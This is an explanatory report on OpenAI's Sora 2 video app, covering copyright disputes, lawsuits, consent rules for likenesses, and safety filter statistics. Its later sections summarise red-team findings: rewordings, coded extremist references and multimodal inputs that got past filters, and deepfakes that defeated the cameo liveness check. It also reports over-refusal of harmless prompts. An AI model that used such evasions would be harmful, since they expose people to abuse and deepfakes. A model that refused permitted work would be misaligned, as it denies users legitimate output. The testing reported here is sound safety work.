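The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major Hollywood studios, took this position in *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025). In the statement, made on 6 October after Altman's promise, the association's chairman, Charles Rivkin, pointedly put the word "soon" in quotation marks. He said that infringing videos had proliferated on Sora and other social media, and that OpenAI, not the owners, was responsible for preventing infringement. He called for immediate action.

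He went no further than a public statement. The association sent its first cease-and-desist letter to a major AI company in February 2026, to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

CODA (2025), an anti-piracy association for Japanese media companies, wrote to OpenAI on 27 October. It wrote on behalf of 36 companies, including Studio Ghibli and the game developer Square Enix, according to GamesRadar+'s *Studio Ghibli, Square Enix, Bandai Namco and more Japanese companies demand OpenAI*. CODA said that much of Sora 2's output closely resembled Japanese content. It added that Japanese law generally requires permission in advance to use copyrighted work, and that responding to objections afterwards does not remove liability.

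CODA asked OpenAI to respond sincerely to its members' complaints about videos and to stop using their work for training without permission. The training request matters more, because OpenAI can't meet it by blocking characters in prompts when the model has still been trained on the work. CODA argued that when a model's output reproduces specific works, the copying during training may itself infringe copyright.

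Altman had acknowledged in his post that people were generating a lot of videos with Japanese characters. He praised Japan's "remarkable creative output" and said that OpenAI was struck by how deep users' connection to it was.

Mark Lemley, a professor at Stanford Law School, told CNBC (*Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble*, 2025) that many of the videos people would make of cartoon characters would infringe copyright, and that OpenAI was exposing itself to "quite a lot" of lawsuits. He also thought that owners would care about losing control over what their characters say and do, and compared this to Taylor Swift not wanting videos in which she appears to say things she never said. For the same reason, a studio might object even to a video that doesn't reduce its sales, such as one in which a children's character swears at police officers.

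### What could OpenAI answer?

Altman's main answer was that Sora enabled "interactive fan fiction", which would deepen fans' attachment to characters and so benefit their owners. That may well be true for some owners, and it gives them a reason to grant permission, but OpenAI still needed to ask. Sora also differed from ordinary fan fiction, which amateurs write and usually give away, because OpenAI generated the videos on its own computers and planned to charge for them.

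OpenAI also promised to take down infringing videos on request, but it's doubtful that this would have protected it from copyright liability. US law protects websites that host their users' material if, among other conditions, they remove infringing items once the owner tells them. Congress wrote that protection for material that users upload, but OpenAI's own model generated Sora's videos.

OpenAI's best legal defence was fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Rachel Barkin, in *OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate*, applies it separately to training and to the finished videos. This matters because the company could win on training and still lose on the videos.

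To defend how it trained Sora 2, OpenAI could use the argument it has made against *The New York Times*, which sued it for copying millions of articles to train language models. OpenAI says this use is transformative, meaning it adds something new or serves a different purpose, because the models' output is substantially different from the articles. It relies partly on a 2015 ruling that Google could scan books to show searchers short snippets. The court found that Google was providing information about the books and not a substitute for them.

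For the videos, courts would weigh four factors:

- **Purpose and character of the use.** Courts favour transformative and non-commercial uses. OpenAI could say that SpongeBob at a traffic stop is a new scene. But in a 2023 case about Andy Warhol's use of a photograph, the Supreme Court held that adding something new is not enough by itself. If the new work has much the same purpose as the original and is commercial, this factor will probably count against it. A funny SpongeBob video has much the same purpose as SpongeBob.
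- **Nature of the original.** Creative works get more protection than factual ones, which would count against OpenAI.
- **Amount taken.** Even a small borrowing can count heavily if it takes the "heart" of the work. For a cartoon, the main character is arguably just that.
- **Effect on the market.** Sora videos might compete with the originals as entertainment, although a ten-second joke is a poor replacement for an episode.

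Parody could help OpenAI with the last two factors. Barkin suggests that a parody could justify taking more of the original and is less likely to compete with it. But US courts are more lenient toward a work that makes fun of its source than toward one that borrows a famous character for some other joke. Much of what people made in Sora's first week seems to have borrowed characters for other jokes.

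Some videos would probably have qualified as fair use, but OpenAI would have struggled to defend the whole policy that way. Fair use depends on the details of each work, and the policy allowed every character whose owner had not objected.

### Who is liable for a user's video?

A user types the prompt, but the developer's computers make the video. If a court decides that the developer made the infringing copy, the developer is directly liable. If it decides that the user did, the developer may still be liable for contributing to the infringement, but the copyright owner has to prove more.

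Developers would prefer courts to see their models as tools. The classic precedent is a 1984 Supreme Court case about Sony's Betamax video recorder. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* discusses the case in connection with AI. Hollywood studios argued that Sony was responsible when people used the recorder to copy television programmes. The court held that a company may sell a copying device that is capable of substantial uses that don't infringe copyright. Sora 2 clearly had many such uses.

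The comparison has a weakness, though. Once Sony had sold a recorder, it couldn't see or prevent what the buyer did with it. Sora was hosted, so OpenAI received every request and could refuse it. That control makes a hosted model safer, but it also makes it harder for the developer to argue that misuse is the user's responsibility. The developer of an open-weight model is closer to Sony's position, at least for what people do with copies on their own machines.

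In the ruling most relevant to Sora, a federal judge in California refused in May 2026 to dismiss a lawsuit by Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. against MiniMax, the Chinese company that later released the open-weight H3 model. The studios had sued over Hailuo AI, MiniMax's hosted generator of images and short videos. Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) reported the decision.

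Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) explains the reasoning. MiniMax argued that the studios had not plausibly claimed copyright in the characters separately from the films they appeared in. The judge disagreed, because copyright also covers "sufficiently distinctive" elements of a work, and the studios had identified dozens of well-known characters that met this standard. The judge also found that samples the studios' lawyers had generated made it plausible that Hailuo readily produces infringing images when users ask for them.

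The judge also allowed the claim that MiniMax had contributed to its users' infringement. MiniMax had advertised Hailuo with AI-generated pictures of the studios' characters and had paid Instagram users to do the same. That could count as encouraging people to infringe.

The judge was deciding whether the case could continue, which depends on whether the plaintiff's allegations could support a claim if true. The ruling therefore didn't establish that MiniMax had infringed anything, but it did show that a video generator's developer can't easily get such a case dismissed early by blaming users.

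Most of the reasoning about the videos would apply to Sora 2 as it was at launch, since Sora also produced well-known characters on request. It would have been harder to claim that OpenAI had encouraged infringement, because the sample videos in its launch announcement featured Vikings, a dragon and Bigfoot, and no studio's characters. Still, a studio could have cited the opt-out policy and Altman's enthusiasm for fan fiction as evidence.

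Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are also suing Midjourney, an American maker of image and video generators, in a case that tests how much a company must encourage infringement to be liable for what its users do. In July 2026, Midjourney asked the court to rule in its favor on the claims that it was responsible for its users' infringement. It argued that an online service isn't liable merely because some people misuse it, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026).

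The dispute depends partly on a March 2026 Supreme Court decision that limited internet service providers' liability for their customers' infringement. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reported that the studios say Midjourney has misread the decision and that they can still sue a company for intentionally promoting infringement. In August, Midjourney replied that the studios had shown no "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement of infringement, according to MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026).

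If Midjourney's argument succeeds, it will help developers that stay quiet about what their models can copy, but it won't settle whether a developer infringes directly when its own computers generate the picture.

The studios are also investigating how Midjourney trained its models. On 29 September, the court approved a procedure requiring Midjourney to copy all the images and videos it used to train five generations of its models into storage that the studios' lawyers control, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). OpenAI has never published comparable detail about Sora 2's training data.

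### The Disney licence

Disney had opted out of Sora and belonged to the association that had condemned it, but in December 2025 it agreed to license its characters to OpenAI. Under the deal, Sora users would be able to generate more than 200 of the characters from early 2026, and Disney+ would show some of their videos. *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI* reported that Disney would also take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI and become a major customer, but that the deal still needed further negotiation and board approval.

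Disney's licence set the kind of rules that Altman had said character owners wanted. It didn't cover the characters' voices or any human actors. It prohibited sex, drugs and alcohol, and Disney's characters couldn't appear with those of other companies. In the first week of October, by contrast, users had put Pikachu and SpongeBob, who belong to different companies, in the same video.

The deal is the best evidence for Altman's claim that owners would accept Sora once they had control. But it is only one deal, and it included shares and a business partnership as well as characters, so it is weak evidence of what other owners would have accepted. The deal also weakened OpenAI's fair-use position. Courts consider harm to the market for licences as well as to sales of the original, and Disney had shown that a market for licensing characters for AI videos could exist.

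Disney had licensed its characters for use in Sora, but on 24 March 2026, less than four months after the deal, OpenAI announced that it would close the service.

### Photos of other people

The last significant change loosened a rule. The policy that OpenAI published on 23 March 2026 allowed users to turn photos of family and friends into videos if they first attested that they had the consent of the people pictured and the right to upload the photos.

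This was a much weaker form of consent than a cameo, for which people had to record themselves. With a photo, OpenAI had only the uploader's word. Someone who wants to misuse another person's photo can also tick a box, so this gives little protection to the people who most need it.

OpenAI tried to make up for this with stricter filters. It said it allowed less in videos made from photos of people than in videos made from cameos, and less still if the photo showed a child or someone who looked young. Videos made from photos of people would also always carry a watermark when users shared them. But while people with cameos could see and delete any video that included them, OpenAI mentioned no such right for people in uploaded photos, who might never learn that the videos existed.

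The March policy also gave people with cameos a stricter setting that limited videos showing them in embarrassing situations or with major changes to their appearance. But OpenAI had become less strict about visible watermarks. At launch, it had said that all videos carried one, and now it said that "many" did.

OpenAI announced Sora's closure the day after it published this policy, and the app stayed open for another 33 days.

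## How well did the remaining safeguards work?

In OpenAI's own tests, Sora 2's filters caught at least 95 percent of the videos that broke its rules on sex, violence, self-harm, hate and political persuasion. Outside testers got forbidden videos much more often, partly because they tried different things. OpenAI also left a lot out of its published results, which makes the figures harder to interpret.

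### What happened to a request

The first checks covered the prompt and any uploaded picture. OpenAI used classifiers and lists of blocked words, and it adjusted the lists after outside testers probed the system.

A harmless picture and a harmless sentence can produce a forbidden video when combined. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photo of two presidential candidates with an instruction to make them hug. The researchers built 392 such pairs and found that filters examining only the text or only the picture failed about 80 percent of the time across seven of the ten categories of harm. For the first Sora, OpenAI had dealt with this problem by giving a language model the text and the picture together.

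After the model had made a video, a second set of checks covered some of its frames, a transcript of the speech and a written description of the scene. Each can reveal harm that the others miss, such as nudity in a frame or a spoken threat in the transcript. The first Sora's child-safety classifiers examined two frames per second and its election filter examined one, but OpenAI gave no rate for Sora 2. Sampling frames works well for nudity, which usually stays on screen for a while, but badly for harm that depends on motion. *VMDT* (Potter, Wang et al., 2025) mentions rapid flashing, which can trigger epileptic seizures but doesn't show up in still frames.

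The most unusual check was the reasoning model, which OpenAI called Safety Reasoner. An ordinary classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples rather than from the rule itself, so the developer has to retrain it if the rule changes. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), Safety Reasoner instead receives the written policy along with the content and works out whether the policy forbids it. This let OpenAI change a rule faster than it could retrain a classifier. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements.

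The drawback of safety reasoning is that it uses a lot of computing power, up to 16 percent of the total in some launches. OpenAI did not say whether Sora 2's launch was one of them. Reasoning is also not always more accurate. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still do better than the public version of the tool.

OpenAI wrote that it often starts with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks, but it started with looser policies for copyrighted characters and dead public figures and tightened them later.

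OpenAI applied stricter thresholds for blocking content to users it believed were under 18, and even stricter ones to videos made from uploads that seemed to show a minor. A classifier typically gives each item a score, and the developer chooses the score at which to block it. Lowering this threshold catches more violations but also blocks more harmless videos.

Safeguards for minors only work if the system can tell who is a minor. OpenAI reported that the first Sora's age classifier recognised 98 percent of realistic children in a test of nearly 5,000 images. But it also flagged 31 percent of cartoon and other fictitious children, which OpenAI meant to allow, and about one in five of its flags was a false alarm. OpenAI was still working on predicting users' ages when it released Sora 2.

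OpenAI scanned videos again, with stricter thresholds, before they appeared in the feed. After that, it relied on user reports, automated searches for patterns of misuse, and human reviewers, who focused on what OpenAI called the "highest-impact harms". Users could report videos, profiles and comments from the start, and by March 2026 they could also report direct messages and characters. But users can report a video only after seeing it, and someone who makes an abusive video in private and downloads it is unlikely to report it.

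### OpenAI's own test

OpenAI tested the filters with thousands of prompts that testers had written to provoke forbidden videos. It ran them through the version of the model without trained-in limits and graded the results. It then measured the share of violating videos the filters caught (recall) and the share of harmless videos they let through. Blocking harmless videos is called over-refusal.

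| Category | Violating videos caught | Harmless videos let through | Harmless videos blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual content, without a real person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% | 3.80% |
| Adult nudity and sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% | 2.40% |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% | 5.40% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% | 3.00% |
| Political persuasion that broke the rules | 95.52% | 98.67% | 1.33% |
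| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% | 0.89% |

The self-harm filter caught the most violations and also blocked the most harmless videos, as you would expect from a strict threshold. That strictness seems reasonable, since missing a video that encourages suicide is much worse than blocking a sad scene.

An example based on the first row shows what these percentages could mean in use. It assumes that Sora receives a million requests and that 1 percent of them are for forbidden sexual content. OpenAI didn't publish the real share.

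| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 9,604 | 396 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 37,620 | 952,380 | 990,000 |

The filters block 47,224 videos, of which only 9,604, or about one in five, break the rule. The filters classify about 96 percent of both violating and harmless videos correctly, but harmless requests outnumber violating ones 99 to 1, so a small error rate on the harmless ones produces many false alarms. If 10 percent of requests were violating, about three in four blocks would be correct.

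Misses add up too. At Sora's roughly seven million requests a day, the same assumptions would let through nearly 2,800 violating videos daily.

### Why real use would give different numbers

People write adversarial prompts to get past the filters. An ordinary user's blunt request for pornography is easier to stop, so the filters may have caught a larger share of casual violations than the table suggests. But determined users keep adapting after a release, and a fixed set of prompts can't include tricks that nobody has thought of yet.

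Over-refusal is probably less common in everyday use than these figures suggest. The harmless videos in such a test tend to resemble prohibited content, like a medical examination or a stage fight. An ordinary request, such as a dog on a skateboard, is much less likely to trigger a filter, so the example's figure of 37,620 wrongly blocked videos is probably too high.

The test also left out any protection OpenAI had trained into the public model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) shows how much such training can matter in a later image generator. In the standard mode, 22.0 percent of the images made from adversarial prompts broke the rules, and the filters caught 96.1 percent of those. In a slower "thinking" mode, which OpenAI had trained to turn bad requests into acceptable pictures, 6.7 percent broke the rules, and the filters caught 87.5 percent of those. Yet 99.1 percent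 of attempts ended safely in the standard mode and 99.2 percent in the thinking mode, so the share of rule-breaking images that a filter catches is a poor measure of the whole system's safety. OpenAI also warned that its test prompts did not reflect what people normally ask for.

Repeated attempts work in the user's favour. If each attempt at a forbidden sexual video has a 3.96 percent chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

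*P*(at least one success) = 1 − 0.9604^*n*

That comes to 33 percent after ten attempts and 87 percent after fifty. The formula assumes that each attempt is independent, which isn't quite true. Some prompts will fail every time, while a user who learns from the refusals can improve the odds. OpenAI reported that the first Sora's testers learned this way and sometimes reached forbidden content in several steps when they couldn't reach it in one. In a test of Sora 2 for the news-rating company NewsGuard, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025, *OpenAI's Sora*) got videos for 11 of 20 false news claims at the first attempt and for 16 after up to two rewordings.

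A company that hosts its model can suspend users who repeatedly try to get around its safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it penalised violations, but the system card has no figures on how many accounts were penalised or how quickly.

### What the system card omits

The Sora 2 card doesn't give the number of prompts in each category. The first Sora's card listed about 200 violating samples for each. If the Sora 2 samples were that size, a 96 percent catch rate would have a margin of error of nearly three points either way, so most of the differences between the rows in the table could be due to chance.

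It also doesn't show whether Sora 2's output checks caught much that the prompt checks missed, and results from OpenAI's other generators differ on this. For the first Sora, OpenAI reported that prompt checks caught 97.25 percent of sexual requests, and that checks on the finished video raised the figure only to 97.59 percent. Output checks added much more in ChatGPT Images 2.0. In its standard mode, the prompt checks alone would have caught 77.2 percent of violating images and the image checks alone 87.3 percent, compared with 96.1 percent for the two together.

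The biggest omission is deception. OpenAI named misleading videos as one of Sora 2's main risks, but the only related result is the row on political persuasion. For the first Sora, OpenAI had tested a filter for deceptive election content on about 500 synthetic prompts. The filter caught 98.23 percent of violations, and 88.80 percent of its flags were correct. OpenAI did explain that deception is hard to filter because it often depends on context. A video of a flooded city is fine in a disaster film but harmful if someone posts it as news, and a classifier can't distinguish these uses from the video alone. OpenAI hoped that watermarks and metadata would help with such cases. But the card also mentions classifiers for certain kinds of fraud, and it gives no results for them, although OpenAI could have tested them.

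OpenAI also published no child-safety figures and little about the outside testers' results. It listed the subjects they tested and said their findings had led to improvements, but didn't say how many videos the testers tried to make, how often they succeeded or which weaknesses remained at launch. For the first Sora, it had at least disclosed that testers in nine countries attempted more than 15,000 generations.

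### What outside testers found

For its report *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs*, the ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism, gave 50 prompts to four video generators between August and October 2025. Sora 2 refused the most, at 30, while Google's Veo 3 refused ten, a model from Hedra refused two and the first Sora refused none. Sora 2's refusal rate of 60 percent was still far below the 96.82 percent that OpenAI reported for extremism and hate.

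The two figures measure different things. ADL counted every prompt that a tool failed to refuse, whereas OpenAI counted finished videos that it judged to break its own policy. Many of ADL's prompts relied on coded references. One asked for a cartoon child in a shirt with a number on it, which looks innocent unless you know the number is the name of a violent online network.

But Sora 2 also illustrated a familiar conspiracy theory by making a video of a visibly Jewish man operating a weather-control machine. It had a slight advantage in the test, because ADL had sent OpenAI some of the prompts after trying the first Sora, and Sora 2 refused several of those. With only 50 prompts, the 60 percent figure could easily be off by ten points or more, but not by enough to close the gap.

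The violence filter also failed in some cases. 404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Floods Social Media With Videos of Women Being Strangled* describes accounts on X and TikTok devoted to such videos, one of which had posted dozens since mid-October. That many videos from one account suggests that someone had found a reliable way past the filters.

Ekō, one of two groups that tested the protections for teenagers, reports in *OpenAI’s Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist, and harmful content* (2025) that its researchers used teen accounts to make 22 harmful videos, including depictions of drug use, self-harm and school shootings. The test shows that the stricter thresholds could fail, but it doesn't measure how often they did.

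Ekō's findings about the feed are more damning. Within minutes of sign-up, Sora recommended antisemitic, racist and violent videos to the teen accounts, although OpenAI had promised a feed suitable for teenagers. Unlike a user's private drafts, these were videos that OpenAI had chosen to show people and could have checked first.

Common Sense Media (2025), an American non-profit that reviews media for families, rated Sora an "Unacceptable Risk" for teenagers. It judged Sora's safeguards significantly weaker than ChatGPT's, even on teen accounts. Parents could turn off the personalised feed, continuous scrolling and direct messages, but couldn't see what their children were making or get alerts about it.

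Sora 2 could also be too strict. In *ICAT*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether six video models could predict accidents by asking them to show robots doing dangerous things, such as dropping frozen food into hot oil. Sora 2 refused 42 percent of the requests, although the prompts didn't mention the expected accident. For 214 of the 909 scenes, the researchers reworded the prompt more neutrally without changing its meaning.

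In OpenAI's test, by comparison, the violence filter blocked only 3 percent of harmless videos. Robot accidents are an unusual subject, so 42 percent isn't an estimate for ordinary users, but a low average can hide a very high rate on particular subjects. The rewording also suggests that some refusals depended more on the wording than on the scene. That would help explain why Sora 2 could refuse a robot in a kitchen but accept a coded reference to an extremist group.

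### How other video models did

There are larger independent benchmarks. The main ones did not include Sora 2, but they are useful for judging how hard the problem is and how much difference safeguards make.

Potter and colleagues gave 780 harmful prompts in 13 categories to seven models. They recorded how often each model failed to refuse and how often it produced a harmful video. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged ten frames from each video, and its labels matched those of human annotators 86 percent of the time.

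| Model | Type | Prompts not refused | Prompts that led to a harmful video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Reel | Hosted | 37% | 10% |
| Luma | Hosted | 75% | 17% |
| VideoCrafter2 | Open-weight | 100% | 24% |
| OpenSora 1.2 | Open-weight | 100% | 33% |
| Vchitect-2.0 | Open-weight | 100% | 33% |
| CogVideoX-5B | Open-weight | 100% | 36% |
| Pika | Hosted | 97% | 40% |

The open-weight models refused no requests. Pika, a hosted model, refused almost none and had the worst result, so hosting a model helps only if the developer uses the control that hosting provides. Nova Reel, which had the best result, belongs to Amazon, where two of the paper's authors worked.

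Half of the test prompts disguised a harmful aim as something innocent. The hosted models refused fewer of these, but six of the seven models produced fewer harmful videos from them. Potter and colleagues attribute this to a lack of ability, because the models often failed to work out or draw what the prompt implied. If they are right, models will lose this accidental protection as they improve.

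*Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with 11,024 harmful requests that combined text, images, audio and video in eleven ways. ByteDance's hosted Seedance 2.0 produced the intended harmful video 34 percent of the time. The rate was higher for three open-weight models, at 73 percent for MiniMax H3, 79 percent for daVinci-MagiHuman and 92 percent for LTX-2. Not every model accepted every combination of inputs, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap between Seedance and the others is too large for this difference to explain.

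Three human experts labelled all the videos in this study and were unanimous on 96 percent of them. Three AI judges agreed on only 62 percent, and they sometimes missed harm that came from the picture and sound together. This is a reason to be cautious about automated safety tests of any model with sound. The Sora 2 system card doesn't specify whether people or an AI model graded its test videos.

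Jiang and colleagues also tested eight existing filters on the requests. The best caught 71.5 percent overall, ranging from 86 percent of openly harmful requests to 50 percent of those the researchers had altered to evade detection. It also wrongly flagged 24 percent of 550 harmless requests. The researchers then trained their own filter, which caught 86 percent and wrongly flagged 8.6 percent. These filters checked only the requests, so their scores aren't comparable with OpenAI's results for finished videos.

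Seedance's commercial safeguards were weakest when a request combined text, audio and video. Two-thirds of attempts to bypass them with that combination succeeded. Seven of the eleven input combinations included an uploaded video, which Sora 2 didn't accept at launch. Refusing whole types of input blocks many legitimate uses, but it doesn't depend on a classifier being right.

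## What happened to people whose faces and voices were used?

OpenAI relied on consent to govern the use of people's likenesses, since a filter can detect nudity or blood in a video but not whether the person shown would object. People who recorded a cameo decided who could use it, and the rules barred videos of all other living people. Users had a fair amount of control over who could use their faces but, at first, very little over what those people did with them. Dead public figures had no protection until their families complained.

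### Recording a cameo

Nicole Nguyen, a Wall Street Journal columnist, tried the feature and described it in an article that the Greek news site To Vima republished. She looked into her phone's camera, moved her head and read three numbers aloud from the screen. Within minutes she had videos of herself climbing out of a pit full of USB cables and winning an Oscar for her early bedtime. Her teeth and some of her expressions looked wrong, but the resemblance impressed her.

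The recording gave OpenAI the person's face and voice. It was also a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. Someone who played the app an old celebrity interview would presumably fail, because the celebrity wouldn't say the right numbers.

Ostrovsky (2025) reports in *OpenAI's Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* that Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, used deepfakes to get around Sora's check against impersonation within 24 hours. Its researchers impersonated chief executives and entertainers using public footage from earnings calls and interviews. They succeeded with every person they tried, though Ostrovsky doesn't say how many. The company's chief executive, Ben Colman, said "any smart 10th grader" could work out the tools. OpenAI replied that the researchers had built a "sophisticated deepfake system" and that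 it was continually strengthening Sora against such misuse. Both companies had an interest in their own version, but OpenAI didn't dispute that the method had worked.

This weakness was more serious than a single fake video because an impostor who passed the check would also control the cameo and could open it to every user. The real person would get no notices and would have nothing to delete.

After the app accepted a user's recording, the user chose one of four levels of access. OpenAI's *Characters* lists these as "only me", "people I approve", "mutuals" (users who follow each other) and "everyone".

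### What people did with a cameo

Cameo owners could choose who used their faces, but initially had almost no control over what those people did with them, according to 9to5Mac's *When people create Sora deepfakes of you, you can now set limits*. OpenAI's launch statement did mention preferences, but its example was a cameo that always wore a fedora. Creative Bloq reported that Altman was surprised to learn that people didn't want their cameos to say offensive things. His surprise is hard to understand, since letting friends put you in a joke doesn't mean agreeing to be shown giving a racist speech.

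OpenAI then let people write instructions for their cameos, such as not to show them in violent or political videos. The later strict mode limited embarrassing scenes and changes to a person's appearance, and kept traits such as religion and gender presentation broadly the same. It applied to requests from users the cameo's owner didn't follow.

Strict mode was the better design, because written instructions only help against abuse that the owner anticipated. Justine Ezarik, a YouTuber known as iJustine, opened her cameo to everyone and asked people not to abuse it. Within hours of the launch, a user called "JustineLover" posted a series of clips in which sticky white liquid splattered her, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Everything is fake on Silicon Valley’s hottest new social network* (2025), a reprint of a Washington Post report. The account disappeared before the clips reached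 Ezarik's feed. She said she monitored the use of her cameo and deleted anything that crossed a line.

Ezarik had agreed to let anyone use her face, so the app treated the maker of those clips as having permission, though she clearly hadn't agreed to the clips themselves. A ban on nudity wouldn't necessarily have stopped them, since a scene can be sexual to its maker even when everyone in it is dressed.

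The boxer and influencer Jake Paul also let anyone use his cameo, with better results. Users showed him giving makeup tutorials, shoplifting from Taco Bell and robbing a 7-Eleven. He responded with a video in which he threatened to sue over the deepfakes while clumsily putting on makeup. Paul claimed that videos of him got more than a billion views in six days, according to Scientific American's *Jake Paul’s Sora Stunt Previews Risks and Rewards of a Deepfake Marketplace*. He was an OpenAI investor, so the figure deserves some caution.

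Paul earns his living from attention, and much of the benefit to him came from strangers using his face in ways he didn't expect. Most people would lose control of their likeness without gaining the income. Scientific American also warned that malicious prompts or selective editing can still harm people who consent, and that nobody can reset a stolen face like a leaked password.

### Deleting a video

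Cameo owners' strongest protection was the right to delete any video of themselves, published or not. Axios reported at launch that they were also notified when someone used their cameo. OpenAI blocked users from downloading drafts with other people's cameos and watermarked published videos with them. These measures made it hard to use someone's cameo secretly within the app.

But notifications came only after someone had made the video, and deleting it removed only Sora's copy. Anyone who had saved a published clip could post it on TikTok or Facebook, where the people in it could not delete it themselves. Blocking downloads only partly prevents this, because someone can film the screen with another phone.

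A case from before Sora 2 shows how hard it can be to find the copies. Bree Smith, a television meteorologist in Nashville, learned in 2024 that scammers were using fake intimate pictures and videos of her to get money from viewers. Nguyen reports that Smith tracked about 70 fake Facebook accounts. Vermillio, a company that searches the web for people's likenesses, then found thousands more fake pictures and videos and hundreds of accounts on other sites. Its paid plans cost $10 to $99 a month, and a competitor charges public figures up to $2,500. Someone trying to remove copies of a Sora video from other sites would have faced the same kind of search, though Smith's case isn't evidence of harm from cameos because it involved other tools and deliberate fraud.

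### Harassment of people without a cameo

The journalist Taylor Lorenz said her stalker was using Sora to generate videos of her. Futurism cited this as an example of people appearing in videos without opting in. If she had not opted in, the stalker got past the rule on living people, and the cameo controls could not help her. She would have had to find the videos herself or hear about them from someone else.

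In November 2025, J.B. Branch, who works on technology policy at the consumer group Public Citizen, said women were being harassed online with fetishised material that got past the apps' restrictions, Fortune reported. OpenAI had stricter safeguards for videos of real people, including classifiers for nudity and for what it called "racy output". Its own test found a high catch rate, but the test covered only videos that OpenAI had judged to be sexual, so the result doesn't contradict Branch.

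Other demeaning videos weren't sexual. In its tests, the Washington Post generated videos of real people dressed as Nazi generals. New users had to tick boxes agreeing not to depict people without their consent before uploading media, but this was only a promise.

These individual cases and an advocate's description show that people used Sora for harassment, but not how often. Peebles said the app passed a million downloads in under five days, so even a low rate of abuse could have meant many victims. The known cases come mostly from people with large followings, who can get a journalist's attention. Someone whose classmates or former partner made a cruel video of them would be much less likely to appear in the press.

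There is especially little evidence about teenagers. OpenAI limited how others could use teenagers' likenesses and applied tighter filters when its classifiers detected a possible minor in a cameo. Ekō's outside test covered what teen accounts could make and see, but not what other people did with teenagers' faces.

The best available figure comes from a 2024 study by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, which found that 15 percent of American high-school students had heard about non-consensual intimate deepfakes of their classmates. The study predates Sora 2 and covers deepfakes made with any tool. Because it counts students who had heard of a case, and a whole school can hear about one victim, the share of students who were victims was probably much lower. The study does show that schools already had this problem before OpenAI released a free app for making videos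 of friends.

Fred Heiding, a research fellow at Harvard, told Ostrovsky that services like Sora could require verified identification so the authorities could trace people who break the law. Such a requirement might deter a stalker more than a cameo setting would. Heiding acknowledged that ordinary users would also lose their anonymity.

### Bryan Cranston and the actors' union

Users also generated videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his permission. He took the matter to his union, SAG-AFTRA, and on 20 October 2025 he and the union issued a joint statement with OpenAI and the big talent agencies. Cranston said he had been concerned "not just for myself, but for all performers", according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*.

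The statement mostly reaffirmed OpenAI's existing opt-in policy. Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* reproduces the text, in which OpenAI said that artists, performers and other individuals would have the right to decide "how and whether they can be simulated". In practice, OpenAI changed how it enforced the policy, and Cranston thanked the company for improving its safeguards.

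Two of the agencies had been much harsher earlier in the month. Creative Artists Agency said the app exposed its clients to "significant risk", and United Talent Agency called it "exploitation, not innovation". Both opted their clients out of Sora 2, according to *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Living actors should not have needed to opt out under an opt-in rule. The agencies may also have been thinking of their clients' characters and other work, or they may not have trusted the rule.

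The statement gave everyone the same right as Cranston in principle, but he was famous and had an agency and a union that could get OpenAI to negotiate. It is unclear whether an unknown person's complaint would have had the same effect.

### Martin Luther King Jr., Robin Williams and other dead people

The best-documented distress came from the families of dead celebrities. Zelda Williams, daughter of the actor Robin Williams, asked people to stop sending her AI videos of him. She wrote that he would not have wanted this, and compared the videos to "disgusting, over-processed hotdogs" made out of people's lives. Kelly Carlin-McCall, daughter of the comedian George Carlin, said she received daily emails about AI videos of her father and found it "overwhelming, and depressing". Both accounts come from Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025).

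Some of the videos were demeaning. Fortune (2025) reported that clips of Malcolm X showed him making crude jokes and talking about defecating on himself. Videos of Martin Luther King Jr. showed him stealing from a grocery store and speeding away from the police. AFP's *AI resurrections of dead celebrities amuse and rankle* (2025) reported that in others he made monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech. King's daughter Bernice wrote "Please stop" in reply to Williams' appeal, saying she agreed when it came to her own father.

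In mid-October, OpenAI paused all new videos of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request and acknowledged that users had made "disrespectful depictions" of him. Older clips continued to circulate on other social media, according to UATL's *In the age of AI, MLK Jr. has a disturbing new life* (2025). Creative Bloq found that OpenAI still allowed videos of John F. Kennedy, Queen Elizabeth II and Stephen Hawking.

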